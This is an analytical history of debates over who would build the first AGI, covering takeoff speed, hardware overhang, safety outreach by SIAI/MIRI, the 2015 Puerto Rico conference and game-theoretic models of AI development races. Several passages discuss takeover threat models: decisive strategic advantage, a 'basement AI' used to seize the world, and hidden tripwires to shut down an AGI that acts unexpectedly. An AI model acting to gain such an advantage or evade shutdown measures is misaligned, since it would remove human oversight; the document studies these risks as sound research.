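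A high return does not show that one project will win. Yudkowsky asked the question about both a single AI and a worldwide population of AIs, and if developers keep copying each other, the whole industry may take off together. The outcome depends largely on how long a round takes compared with the leader's head start. Suppose the project whose improvements grow by a factor of 1.2 each round has an identical rival that started a month later. If each round takes a month, the leader's latest improvement is always 1.2 times the size of the rival's. If each round takes a day, the leader is thirty rounds ahead and its latest improvement is about 237 times the size of the rival's.

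This arithmetic does not require the leader to be small. Yudkowsky presented the size of the return as an open problem and did not claim to have measured it.

### When software is the obstacle

Carl Shulman of SIAI and Anders Sandberg, who worked on future technologies at Oxford, gave a reason to expect a sudden advance even if earlier progress had been slow. In *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (2010), they discussed a popular forecast that cheap computers as powerful as the brain would lead to human-level software within about two decades, and so to human-level AI before 2060. They doubted that good hardware would lead to good software so reliably.

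Sandberg (2010), in *Why early singularities are softer*, summarised their case. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved comparably. He suggested that AI needs rare insights that have to come one after another, so ten thousand people working for one year probably can't do what a thousand could do in ten years.

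If hardware is the obstacle, somebody will build the first human-level AI as soon as a computer can run it. That computer will be among the largest that any researchers can afford, so there will be little capacity for extra copies, and progress will depend on how quickly people can make more hardware. If software is the obstacle, computers will keep getting cheaper while researchers search for the missing ideas. When researchers find those ideas, there will be far more computing power than one AI needs, a surplus that Shulman and Sandberg called a hardware overhang.

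Suppose a computer that can run one human-level AI costs $100 million and that the price halves every two years. If the software is ready immediately, $100 million buys enough hardware for one AI. If the software takes another twenty years, the same money buys enough for about a thousand, and the hardware for one costs about $100,000. Salamon (2011), also of the Singularity Institute, argued that if software is the bottleneck, the hardware available when it is finished may run AIs that think much faster than humans.

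These two cases also suggest different builders. An AI at the limit of affordable hardware would belong to a government or a large company, while a small team could build one that costs $100,000. The software-limit argument therefore supports the claims that the first project could be small and that it could advance suddenly. But a company with a thousand times as much hardware would have a larger overhang, since it could run a thousand times as many copies once it had the same program. The small team would keep its advantage only as long as it kept the program secret.

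The argument also assumes that the software arrives more or less complete. If an inefficient version comes first, someone with a large computer can use it years before it is cheap to run, and the surplus shrinks before the efficient version appears.

Sandberg thought a late, sudden breakthrough would give the first developer a strong advantage and tempt it to neglect safety, but he did not conclude that a careful group should build AI first. He suggested having institutions ready to limit arms races, perhaps deliberately slowing improvements in computer chips, or working faster on brain emulation (copying a human brain in software), which he expected hardware to limit. But he recognized that few people would pay for years of precautions against something that seemed unlikely. Expecting a sudden advance could therefore lead to several strategies, and SIAI needed further reasons for its own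 choice, such as its low opinion of what governments could do.

### Byrnes and the brain-like method

Many people came to believe that AGI would come from enormous data centres because of large language models, which learn mostly by predicting text. Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies brain-like AI, still expects a small group to build it. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) estimates that more than 95% of people working on AI safety and governance expect language models to develop smoothly into superintelligence. Byrnes thinks these models will never reach it and that somebody will eventually discover a different method with a "simple(ish) core".

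Byrnes's main evidence is the human brain. Its design has to fit into a fairly small genome, and it has changed little since our common ancestors with chimpanzees. Yet it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets, none of which our ancestors needed on the savannah. Byrnes thinks the cortex, the brain's outer layer, is a fairly uniform learning system, and nobody yet knows how it works. He concludes that at least one powerful learning method remains undiscovered.

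Byrnes guesses that training a human-level AI with this method would take about one gaming graphics card, though he expects researchers to use about ten data-centre chips. He thinks getting from the method's first impressive results to superintelligence would take only 0 to 30 more person-years of research, and at most about two years. *AI 2027*, a well-known scenario based on language models, has millions of person-years of research between the same two points. Unlike Yudkowsky, Byrnes expects a sharp takeoff even without self-improvement, because he thinks the method would already be close to superintelligence by the time anyone noticed it.

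If Byrnes is right, tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once they knew how. Knowing the location of every giant data centre would help a government only slightly. Byrnes thinks the researchers who matter are those who experiment with toy models and publish the results, and he calls regulation of them so unlikely that it isn't worth discussing. Campaigns against language models might help these researchers, who can present their own work as the safer alternative. In a reply to *Foom & Doom 1*, one reader concluded that AI governance would then be hopeless and that people would have to solve alignment before anyone invented AGI, as MIRI had believed before 2021.

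But Byrnes considers inventing the method part of the problem. He wants people to work on alignment and on ways to test such an AI safely while the method is still obscure, rather than have a careful group hurry to find it first. SIAI's early strategy combined doubts about regulation with an attempt to win the race. Expecting a small team to build AGI gives Byrnes a strong reason to share those doubts, as it gave Yudkowsky, but that expectation alone does not favour trying to win the race.

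Ryan Greenblatt, another safety researcher, wrote the most detailed reply. Greenblatt argued that the first version of any new method would be inefficient and work only on a very large computer. Somebody with a big cluster would have automated much of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card. Developers could also combine the early version with language models, which would make progress smoother. Greenblatt also argued that a simple core doesn't guarantee quick development. Greenblatt thought a 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern language model, yet getting from that core to today's systems took years of work.

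Byrnes replied that early versions might well work worse, but that the method would do nothing impressive until it was almost finished. Another participant pointed out that evolution works by small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain, they argued, therefore probably combines many separate improvements, and an AI with only some of them should already be useful. A third answered that engineers who copy a steam engine piece by piece may find that it does nothing until they add the last part. The brain's gradual evolution therefore doesn't show whether people would make gradual progress in copying it.

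Greenblatt put the chance of the basement scenario at about 3%. In his version, a small team has less computing power than 32 H100 data-centre chips, and its system goes from unimpressive to superintelligent in under two weeks, before any larger group has powerful AI. Byrnes's claim is much broader and allows up to two years, so 3% is not an estimate of the chance that Byrnes is right. Greenblatt also gave a 10% chance that, before AI can fully automate AI research, a breakthrough will bring at least two years' worth of progress at once. He thought safety researchers paid too little attention to that possibility.

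### What the success of large models changes

Language models have weakened the claim that a few insights are enough. If Greenblatt is right about the 30-page guide, the central ideas are few, but a team that knew them all would still need data, engineering and a great deal of computing. That is closer to Hanson's thousands of small insights than to SIAI's picture. But the success of a method that needs so many resources doesn't rule out one that needs far fewer, and the brain is still good evidence that such a method exists.

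They have also weakened the claim that computers are already fast enough for a small team, at least with current methods. Frontier companies train their best models on about as much hardware as they can get, which matches Sandberg's description of a world where hardware is the obstacle. He considered this the gentler case, because there is less spare capacity when human-level AI arrives. The data centres could still become an enormous overhang if somebody later found a much more efficient method.

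The case for self-improvement has not been weakened in the same way. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* presents its current version, arguing that soon after AI can do all the work of AI research, developers could run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. These could then make AI much more capable through better software, without new chips. One objection is that they would run short of computing power for their experiments. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* concludes that there is a good chance this would not slow the process until its late stages. But running so many researchers takes a lot of hardware, so this version of the argument favours a frontier company over a small team.

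The idea that one project might outgrow the world is harder to judge. Greenblatt counted the huge investment in AI as evidence for a gradual takeoff, because people who expected gradual progress had predicted that investment, while Yudkowsky had not expected early AI to have much economic effect. He thought the evidence favoured the gradual view by only about two to one. At that ratio, a 10% estimate of the chance of a sudden takeoff from a small team would fall to about 5%, and a 90% estimate would fall to about 82%.

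Byrnes's forecast depends heavily on language models failing to reach AGI, a belief he states but does not argue for in the essay. He expected them to remain research tools, like code editors and search engines. If they can do much more of the research than that, a large company's AI systems may find the next method before a small team does.

A small team that finds the method for building AGI may not keep its lead. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) predicts that if language models stop improving, frontier companies will spend a few months trying the alternatives already available, then run the best one with their usual amount of computing power. That would be the situation Hibbard described in 2003, in which individual researchers have the idea and wealthy organisations own the machine. It would not happen if the team kept its method secret, or if, as Byrnes expects,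 the method looked unimportant until it had almost produced a superintelligence.

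## Outreach to researchers, as its planners described it

If researchers have the ideas for AGI and wealthy organisations own the machines, advocates who fear AGI can still try to reach the researchers first. This works only if advocates can find the people who will build AGI, and those people listen and are free to act. Advocates may never find an unknown programmer, and a researcher at a large company may fully agree with them but still have to build what a manager asks for.

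### One builder at a time

In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Yudkowsky recalled arguing with people who intended to build AGI themselves. One of them admired evolutionary algorithms, in which a program generates many variations, keeps the best and varies those again. Yudkowsky more or less convinced him that choosing the right test of fitness would not make the result friendly, and the man lamented that he had almost destroyed the world. Yudkowsky kept trying such arguments until he met a would-be builder who had funding and was a creationist.

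Yudkowsky thought AGI researchers were hard to persuade partly because they lost standing with their peers if they admitted they were not ready to write code. Some had also taken venture capital and promised returns within five years. They feared their rivals too, and told him that if they delayed their work for safety, someone who cared nothing for safety would finish first. He suspected that they could easily imagine a headline about someone else's success but could not really imagine their own mistake killing everyone. He had made the same argument until late 2002, when he looked back at the AI he had proposed in 1997 and decided that it would have been fatal.

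This is one man's guess about other people's feelings, and he admitted such guesses are unsafe. But investors, reputation and rivals can all put pressure on a small team, so even a builder without a manager may be less free to stop than the lone-genius scenario suggests.

Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, commented on the essay. He thought it risky to solve Friendliness first and build AGI afterwards. Without a concrete design to study, he argued, Yudkowsky would probably miss important things. He also thought solving Friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AGI, so Yudkowsky was unlikely to be first. Another reader replied that arriving sooner is pointless unless the plan leads to a good outcome. The advocates had reached a future builder of AGI, but he could take the danger seriously and still disagree about what to do first.

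Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who supported SIAI, debated the usefulness of its work with Karnofsky in a phone call and emails between May and June 2011 (Karnofsky and Tallinn 2011). Tallinn said SIAI's most important contribution by far was pointing out the problem of Friendly AI. The specialised AI developers he had met usually didn't know about the problem, and when they did, he could often trace their knowledge to SIAI. He also quoted Moshe Looks, whom he described as Google's lead AGI developer, as telling a conference in Oxford that AI developers should listen to Yudkowsky. These are one supporter's impressions, but they suggest that ignorance was a bigger obstacle than hostility.

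Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic, joined the call. He suggested that Google, Facebook or a similar company might soon produce insights that changed everyone's view of intelligent systems. Tallinn doubted that any of them would, except perhaps Google, which he said was working on AGI. He thought neuroscientists and AGI start-ups were more likely sources.

Neither Amodei nor Tallinn used his guess to decide whom SIAI should approach. Amodei said that SIAI's research might turn out to be irrelevant. Tallinn knew of between two and five safety-conscious research groups and wanted many more. He valued tools more than awareness, such as a hidden tripwire that would shut down an AGI if it behaved in ways its makers didn't expect. He reasoned that SIAI could make AGI developers more likely to care about safety, and that developers who cared would then need tools.

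### Who would use a theory of Friendliness

SIAI could use its theory of Friendliness to build an AI itself, or it could give the theory to others building one. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky (2012) doubted that sharing the theory would work any better than building the AI.

Karnofsky first considered a programmer who hopes to gain power before rival teams do by letting an AGI act on its own. Ordinary caution already requires programmers to be very sure that a computer will help and not harm before they let it act in the world. A programmer who ignores that rule out of greed would also ignore a theory of Friendliness, since applying it would slow the project just as testing would. Karnofsky concluded that the remedy was security measures to stop people from launching dangerous AIs, not theory or awareness.

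Karnofsky had made a similar argument to Tallinn the year before, when he imagined a "basement AI" that would give its owner a decisive advantage if it started a day before anyone else's. A greedy owner would use it to design superweapons and take over the world. Karnofsky said that in the owner's place he would not trust research on Friendliness even if it were available.

Karnofsky expected more cautious developers to build AGI as a tool, like other software. Google Maps, for example, calculates a route and displays it but does not drive the car. An agent would calculate the best action and then carry it out. Karnofsky thought a tool AGI would be much safer, and so useful for studying Friendliness that it would make SIAI's earlier theory obsolete. On this view, neither reckless nor careful developers would have a use for SIAI's theory.

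This argument is weakest for well-meaning people who do not know that ordinary caution may not be enough. They include the admirer of evolutionary algorithms whom Yudkowsky described and many of the developers Tallinn had met. Outreach can help these people most, unless Karnofsky was right that normal software practice would protect them anyway.

Karnofsky also complained that SIAI's staff spent too much time on blog posts and rationality training, neither of which engaged "the sort of people most likely to be crucial for building AGI". Luke Muehlhauser, SIAI's executive director, read a draft and replied that Karnofsky's complaints were either correct or wrong in ways SIAI had not yet explained clearly.

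### Five people in October 2013

On 27 October 2013 Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser met three of their critics. Karnofsky came with Amodei, by then a post-doctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford, and Jacob Steinhardt, a graduate student in computer science there. Karnofsky opened by saying that he and the other two often called MIRI's strategy bad without really knowing what it was. The transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), is 62 pages long. MIRI said the participants had edited and paraphrased it for clarity, brevity and privacy.

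It is therefore good evidence of the reasons five people were willing to give aloud and later publish, but weaker evidence of their exact words, and it can't show motives they kept to themselves. Two of them were also defending their organisation to a charity evaluator who had declined to recommend it.

Yudkowsky had never had much hope of approaching "a random AGI project 30 years from now" and handing over results that would make its AI safe. He objected that nobody knew how to turn a powerful AI made of arbitrary parts into a Friendly one, so the builders would need to be extraordinarily concerned about safety from the beginning. The careful project did not have to be at MIRI, but he wanted to gather a community of people who would do the research themselves rather than try to influence someone else.

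Muehlhauser, MIRI's director, thought the quickest route to AGI was probably a "massive kluge" of machine learning and specialised algorithms. He thought a team that put safety first would design something very different, as engineers do when they write autopilot software. So he already expected the first AGI to come from methods that MIRI would not choose, and he took this as a reason to start separate work on a safer design.

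Steinhardt replied that there was a sliding scale between technical work and outreach. The more technical work safety researchers do, the later in development a builder can add their results. If safety has to be there from the start, researchers have less technical work but much more outreach, because they have to convince builders before the design is fixed. On this view, how much persuasion a safety plan needs depends on the technical question of how late safety can be added, regardless of whether the builder is a start-up or Google.

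Amodei then gave the example of a system that could see as well as the human visual cortex. He said that in practice Google would probably build it, "maybe within 10 or 20 years", and might sell it for use in planes and robots. He asked whether Yudkowsky would put such a component inside a Friendly AI. Yudkowsky was basically happy to, if people understood its learning algorithm and it only formed beliefs about the world. He was much more nervous about a component that controlled the AI's own thinking, or one that came from a mass of evolving programs nobody understood.

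He did not dispute that Google might be the maker, but he did not propose talking to Google. This is only a partial test, because they were discussing one component rather than a whole AGI. Still, it suggests that he had low hopes for outreach because he believed safety could not be added later, not because he believed the builders would be hidden.

### Which academics, and what for

Karnofsky thought the problem was too hard for Yudkowsky and a team he had trained, and that it needed a decentralised community of brilliant academics, a field like string theory. Muehlhauser acknowledged that people often asked how a non-profit could build Friendly AI before the rest of the world built AGI, and called the objection "quite reasonable". Yudkowsky said that he didn't really think in those terms, and that he saw a problem and tried to direct resources to it.

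Yudkowsky would have found Karnofsky's plan more attractive if he could have imagined it ending well. He could not picture a world in which everybody knew how to build a Friendly AI but nobody had known how to build an AGI five years earlier. He estimated that only a tenth of the work on Friendly AI was specifying how the AI should work out what to value. The rest was building the AI itself to an unusually high standard, and publishing that work would help anyone who wanted to build AGI.

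Muehlhauser thought the real disagreement was about secrecy, and he was puzzled by the idea that MIRI opposed engaging with academia. He spent much of his time on academic outreach, and Yudkowsky had recently lectured at MIT. Muehlhauser had moved MIRI's focus from strategy to technical research at the start of 2013, partly because academics responded better to technical research and partly because he thought nobody else would do it, while other groups had taken over strategy and community-building. None of these reasons depends on who will build AGI.

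The participants also disagreed about which academics to approach. Karnofsky wanted MIRI to talk less to whoever showed an interest, often mathematicians, and more to Steinhardt's colleagues who worked on AI. An exchange about neural networks, the method behind today's language models, supports his advice. Yudkowsky said that neural networks were still around but had lost, and Steinhardt told him they were "the hottest thing around". Yudkowsky answered that the newer kind had better theoretical foundations than the ones he meant. Outreach depends on knowing which researchers are building AI, and in 2013 Steinhardt knew this better than Yudkowsky did.

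Yudkowsky, Karnofsky and Amodei disagreed about whether academics could make progress on Friendly AI. Yudkowsky had noticed that people who proposed ideas for it, unlike experts in computer security, rarely tried to break them. Karnofsky thought this was because they did not yet take the subject seriously, and expected them to improve once it gained some credibility. Amodei objected that it was circular to judge academics by their performance in a field that barely existed. Yudkowsky and Amodei also disagreed about how much help newcomers would need. Yudkowsky thought MIRI would have to solve at least half of a problem before anyone else could work on it, whereas Amodei thought a clear description in plain English would be enough.

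Steinhardt said that companies would have good reasons to get an AI's goals right long before it became superhuman. Yudkowsky asked who was working on it. Steinhardt didn't know of anyone, and Yudkowsky predicted that this would still be true in thirty years.

The dispute was partly about how much warning people would get. Yudkowsky said he would be far more optimistic about civilisation if he expected a series of gradually worsening AI disasters before the fatal one. In another conversation, which Open Philanthropy (2014) published, he said that self-improving AI could come "out of left field", and Karnofsky agreed. If it did, Karnofsky's academics would have to be at work before anything had visibly gone wrong.

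### Whether governments would listen

Karnofsky saw outreach to academics as a way to reach governments. He said that people had sometimes recognised a technology as dangerous and agreed to hold back until everyone was ready, often with a government taking control of it. He expected the same to happen once AI researchers recognised that their work was dangerous.

Yudkowsky brought up Leo Szilard, the physicist who struggled to get people to take nuclear chain reactions seriously. Szilard's efforts led to a letter from Albert Einstein to President Roosevelt, who acted on it. Yudkowsky doubted that a president would act on such a letter today. Amodei answered that the geneticist George Church had won $100 million from President Obama, though he conceded it had taken more than one letter. Karnofsky thought powerful people would readily support caution about any technology with military implications.

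Yudkowsky ranked dangers from easiest to hardest to explain: asteroids, global warming, engineered viruses, nanotechnology and unfriendly AI. He thought governments could understand the first three but not the last two. Prominent researchers might get $100 million for AI to fight terrorists, he said, but he was less sure that anyone could explain Friendly AI to a politician. Amodei thought Yudkowsky was underestimating officials. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had once declined to fund synthetic biology because of safety concerns.

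This pessimism would apply equally whether a government was asked to regulate Google or to search for hackers, so it gave Yudkowsky a reason to neglect regulation regardless of who would build AGI. Policymakers did become interested after the release of ChatGPT, which supports Karnofsky's view that they could be reached. Their interest alone does not show whether they understood the danger Yudkowsky had in mind.

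Yudkowsky said that much of his strategy came from one precedent. The Foresight Institute, which promoted nanotechnology, had "tried academic engagement and it didn't work". Other sources confirm that scientists stayed away. According to notes on the field published by Open Philanthropy (2014), many avoided it because an association with "speculation, dogmatism and alarm" could have damaged their careers. Foresight Institute's *Part I*, a history of the idea, says that scientists did not want the public to expect miracle machines from them, or to blame them for dangers they thought impossible. Muehlhauser (2017) later included molecular nanotechnology among the failures in his study of how new fields grow.

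Academic outreach might still work despite this precedent. Well-known sponsors, modest claims and research money might attract scientists if they had been avoiding alarm and a bad reputation.

### Puerto Rico

In 2013 Muehlhauser was starting a reading group on a nearly complete draft of Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, and invited some researchers from MIRI's workshops. The book came out in 2014 and reached far more people than SIAI's papers had. Elon Musk was among those who recommended it that summer.

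The following January, the Future of Life Institute, a new non-profit led by the physicist Max Tegmark, brought many of the leading builders together at its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). The scientific organisers included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and Stuart Russell, who wrote the standard AI textbook with Norvig. Tallinn helped pay for the conference. The organisers barred journalists and forbade participants to share anyone's remarks without permission, so that people would speak freely.

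The programme mixed ordinary concerns, such as jobs and self-driving cars, with a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk spoke in that session, and Legg, Vinge and Yudkowsky were on the panel. Hanson, Hibbard, Muehlhauser and Steinhardt also attended, as did Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI with Musk and others later that year. A session on law covered how legislation could best protect consumers and the AI industry, and Google's general counsel was on its panel.

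An open letter followed, whose signatories agreed that research on making AI "robust and beneficial" was important and timely, and that people could start on it at once. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015), counted over 70 scientists and safety researchers among the signatories on 11 January. They included DeepMind's founders, about half a dozen other Google employees, Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser. The letter had nearly 7,000 signatures when a magazine for AI researchers printed it as *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and the Future of Life Institute eventually counted more than 8,000. The first 70 signatures are better evidence of the success of outreach than the thousands that followed, because they came from people who were building AI or studying its risks.

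Musk gave $10 million for research, saying that he agreed with the leading researchers who had called AI safety important. Kumar (2015) reported in *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* that 37 teams out of nearly 300 applicants would share about $7 million, or roughly $190,000 each over up to three years. The $7 million was about fourteen times SIAI's annual spending when Karnofsky interviewed its staff in 2011. One grant went to MIRI and another to a new policy centre at Oxford and Cambridge.

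Musk's donation provided $6 million for this round, and Open Philanthropy added $1,186,000. Amodei helped review the first applications. Open Philanthropy considered these the first grants aimed explicitly at mainstream academic work on AI safety. Three of the projects were about AI systems that learn what people want by watching their behaviour. Yudkowsky had expected everyone to neglect a similar problem for thirty years, but academics were working on it in less than two. Philanthropists were paying them, however, so Steinhardt's argument that companies would have their own reasons to do such work remained untested.

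The programme was less successful at reaching people who worked on the newest methods. Open Philanthropy found deep learning, the use of large neural networks, somewhat under-represented among the winners. Some strong teams from leading institutions had withdrawn between rounds. Open Philanthropy did not get to ask them why, but the organisers had advised finalists that requests for less than $100,000 were more likely to succeed, and the teams may have thought that so little money did not justify a long application.

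A major funder of outreach also worried that more attention to AI safety might lead to counterproductive regulation, though it expected the grants to reduce that risk overall. By 2015 the likely builders of AGI included some of the best-known companies in the world, which regulators could easily have identified, yet the funder still saw regulation partly as a danger. Knowing that large companies might build AGI was evidently not enough to make people want laws to control them.

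### When the researchers have employers

By 2015 advocates knew where to find many of the builders and had persuaded them to listen. The conference may have contributed little to this, since Legg was already debating the subject with Yudkowsky in 2008 and DeepMind's founders helped organise the event. But the conference made the subject more respectable for academics, who could now get a grant to work on it and point to thousands of colleagues who thought it worthwhile.

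It is much less clear that the people who listened were free to act. Signing the letter did not oblige anyone to delay a project or cancel a product. Tallinn compared building advanced AI to launching a rocket, where the first challenge is to maximise acceleration and the next is to steer. A company could easily accept this message, because it could hire people to work on steering without slowing down. In 2013, Yudkowsky had asked for something much more demanding, a project designed around safety from the beginning.

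An academic who becomes worried about AGI can change research topics, but a company researcher needs the agreement of a manager, who has to think about investors and competitors. In 2008 Yudkowsky described individuals who would not stop their work because they had promised returns or feared that a rival would win. A large company has the same reasons not to stop, with far more money at stake, and one persuaded employee usually can't overrule the company.

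Employees can still do safety research where they are, refuse particular work, or resign. Some who resigned started their own companies, as Amodei and his colleagues did when they left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Outreach may therefore have changed who was competing to build AGI without reducing the competition, and may even have added competitors.

In 2015 Tegmark's Future of Life Institute asked for research and relied on agreement among researchers, many of whom worked for AI companies. In a February 2026 statement from the institute, Tegmark said that no company's own rules should decide whether people are safe and keep their rights, and he called on lawmakers to put limits into law. The change fits the view that persuasion is not enough when companies build AI, but lawmakers had also become much more interested in AI by then, so the institute may simply have been taking a new opportunity.

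## Formal models of a race between developers

Companies and governments can fear a close rival as much as the would-be builders who argued with Yudkowsky did. Starting in 2009, a few writers studied the race itself. They could ask how many capable rivals there would be and how badly each would want to win, without assuming who would build AGI.

### Governments in the race

Several authors wanted regulation to slow AI down, so that people would have time to make it safe. Supporters of the Singularity replied that competition between countries would defeat any regulation, and some cited the failure to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Shulman (2009) took up this dispute in *Arms control and intelligence explosions* and examined how AI differs from nuclear weapons.

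Shulman and Armstrong (2011) described several differences between an AGI race and the nuclear arms race. The first five nuclear powers tested their first bombs in 1945, 1949, 1952, 1960 and 1964, and a country that was years behind could still catch up. In a local takeoff, a lead of a few months might put one state many generations of technology ahead, far enough to disarm its nuclear-armed rivals safely. The research would also be more dangerous, because an accident could kill everyone. Since everyone would share that risk but the winner would get most of the benefit, each state might accept risks that all of them together would refuse.

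States therefore had stronger reasons to agree on a treaty than they had with nuclear weapons, but Shulman and Armstrong expected it to be harder to enforce. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large, recognisable equipment, whereas AI research seemed to need only skilled people and computers. Inspectors would have to monitor both throughout every country that signed. The builder they described was a government, but its project would be almost as hard to detect as a hacker's. If that government secretly set off an intelligence explosion, it could then ignore any sanctions.

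In 2010 Shulman helped write the SIAI paper that described AI as mainly a software problem that needed new insight. In 2011 he wrote about an AI Manhattan Project, so he evidently did not treat one kind of builder as certain. A reader of the 2011 abstract asked about the possibility of a race between corporations and gave IBM as an example.

In *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race* (Center on Long-Term Risk, 2013), Brian Tomasik argued that governments might well build AGI first. He thought powerful militaries would see AGI as a matter of national security and would not leave it in private hands for long. He expected the US military to confiscate the project from a company such as Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He thought a project could stay private if it reached a takeoff before anyone noticed, stayed hidden, or moved to a country that would protect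 it.

Tomasik expected governments to build AGI, in which case better relations between countries would make it safer. He suggested stronger international institutions, better ways to verify treaties, and more trade. But he suspected that research like MIRI's was still worth more, and recommended international cooperation to donors who did not want to fund MIRI.

### The 2013 model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned the race into a mathematical game. They wrote of "teams", which could be states, companies or laboratories. The rules are short:

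- Each of n teams has a capability c, a random number spread evenly between 0 and some maximum.
- Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- The team with the highest c − s builds the first AGI.
- The winner's AGI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A rival's success is worth 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

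The authors looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can do better by changing only its own.

Suppose every team's capability is public and the leader is ahead of the runner-up by D. If the leader chooses safety s, the runner-up can overtake only with a safety level just below s − D. Overtaking is then worth about s − D to the runner-up, because that is the chance that its own AGI succeeds. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds multiplied by what that success is worth to a rival. The runner-up gains nothing by overtaking as long as

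s − D ≤ s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader therefore chooses a safety level of D/e, or 1 if D/e is greater than 1. This is the highest level at which it still wins the race, so choosing a lower one would be a needless risk. For example, if the two best teams have capabilities of 0.7 and 0.4, the lead D is 0.3. At e = 1 the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3, which leaves a 70% chance of disaster. At e = 0.5 it chooses 0.6, and the chance falls to 40%.

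When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the best two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). At e = 1 the leader's safety level equals its lead, so the chance of disaster is 1 − 1/(n + 1), or 2/3 for two teams and 5/6 for five. The paper's general formula gives the same figures. Extra teams add danger because they shorten the winner's average lead, even though only the winner's precautions affect the outcome.

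Armstrong and colleagues also varied what the teams know and how much capability matters. Complete safety always costs a team one point, which decides many races when capabilities range from 0 to 1 but fewer when they range from 0 to 4. At e = 1 their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Range of capability | Teams know no capabilities | Each team knows only its own | Teams know all capabilities |
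|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 to 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0 to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 2 | 0 to 4 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| 5 | 0 to 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0 to 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0 to 4 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Risk falls as capability matters more, because a team then gains less by cutting corners. Knowledge of capabilities never lowers the risk in this table, and often raises it. Teams that know they are nearly equal have a strong reason to drop their precautions. If each team knows only its own capability, the weak teams take the most risk, but a weak team wins only when all the others are weak too.

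In the model, there is an exception when teams are less hostile and capability matters little: making capabilities public lowers the risk. For two teams with e = 0.5 and capabilities up to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% if each team knows only its own capability, but 42% if both capabilities are public.

"Racing to the Precipice" recommends building trust between groups, merging projects, and favouring kinds of research in which taking risks gains little. OpenAI's later promise to assist a rival that was close to AGI resembles a merger. Such remedies need a modest number of teams that can find one another, and an unknown programmer cannot join a merger. Within the model, then, the strategy does depend on the developers. But the paper starts from a race between several teams, so the model cannot show what recommendations would have followed from expecting a lone genius.

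### Bostrom on the size of projects

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) discussed the race as part of a wider account of who might build AGI and who might stop them. He used the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a lead large enough for one project to dominate the world, and argued that a fast takeoff would make such a lead more likely.

Bostrom thought that copying a human brain in software would take a large programme with a lot of equipment. For AI, he could not rule out a small team or even a lone hacker, since one person might add the last idea to decades of other people's work. Small projects would also be harder to notice. He expected a government that saw a takeoff coming to nationalise any project on its own territory, and perhaps to steal or destroy one abroad, but he saw little sign that intelligence agencies were looking for promising AI projects.

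Bostrom favoured collaboration because it would reduce haste and let researchers share ideas about controlling AI. Tomasik pointed out that competing teams also withhold ideas about making AI more capable. Secrecy therefore slows AI development as well as making AI less safe, and he could not tell which effect was larger.

Collaboration and government takeover both require somebody to notice the project first. Bostrom's proposals therefore fit a large laboratory better than a hacker, though he took both possibilities seriously.

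### When information makes the race safer

In the 2013 model, the team with the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. Luck matters less when a parameter called decisiveness is higher. A state whose score is 0.1 higher than its rival's has a 62% chance of winning at a decisiveness of 5 and a 99% chance at 50. With unlimited decisiveness, the model gives the same results as the 2013 one.

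The finding about information can reverse when luck plays a larger part in the race. If a small lead is unlikely to settle the race, two states that know they are equally capable gain little by neglecting safety, so they become much more careful. A weak state that does not know its rival's capability still has reason to take risks. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plotted, public information was safer than private information below a decisiveness of about 6 and more dangerous above it. Having no information, even about their own capabilities, was still at least as safe for the states as either.

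The paper gives historical examples of both effects. In the late 1950s the US Air Force wrongly believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and the United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. The launch of Sputnik gave the Americans accurate news of a close rival and made them hurry. These cases show how the model could apply, but they don't test it, because they were chosen as illustrations.

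Stafford, Trager and Dafoe found in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that a larger gap between developers lowers the risk when they are mild rivals but raises it when they are bitter ones, so a close race may not be the most dangerous kind.

Teams in the 2013 model choose a safety level once and cannot respond to each other. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) studied two firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the leading firm's capability exceeds the level of safety knowledge, a disaster could end both firms' profits. Each firm's profits grow at a rate α as its own capability increases and shrink at a rate β as its rival's capability increases.

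If both firms slow down to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of (1 − g)(α − β). A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α, because it also falls behind. These two amounts are the thresholds that determine whether the firms race.

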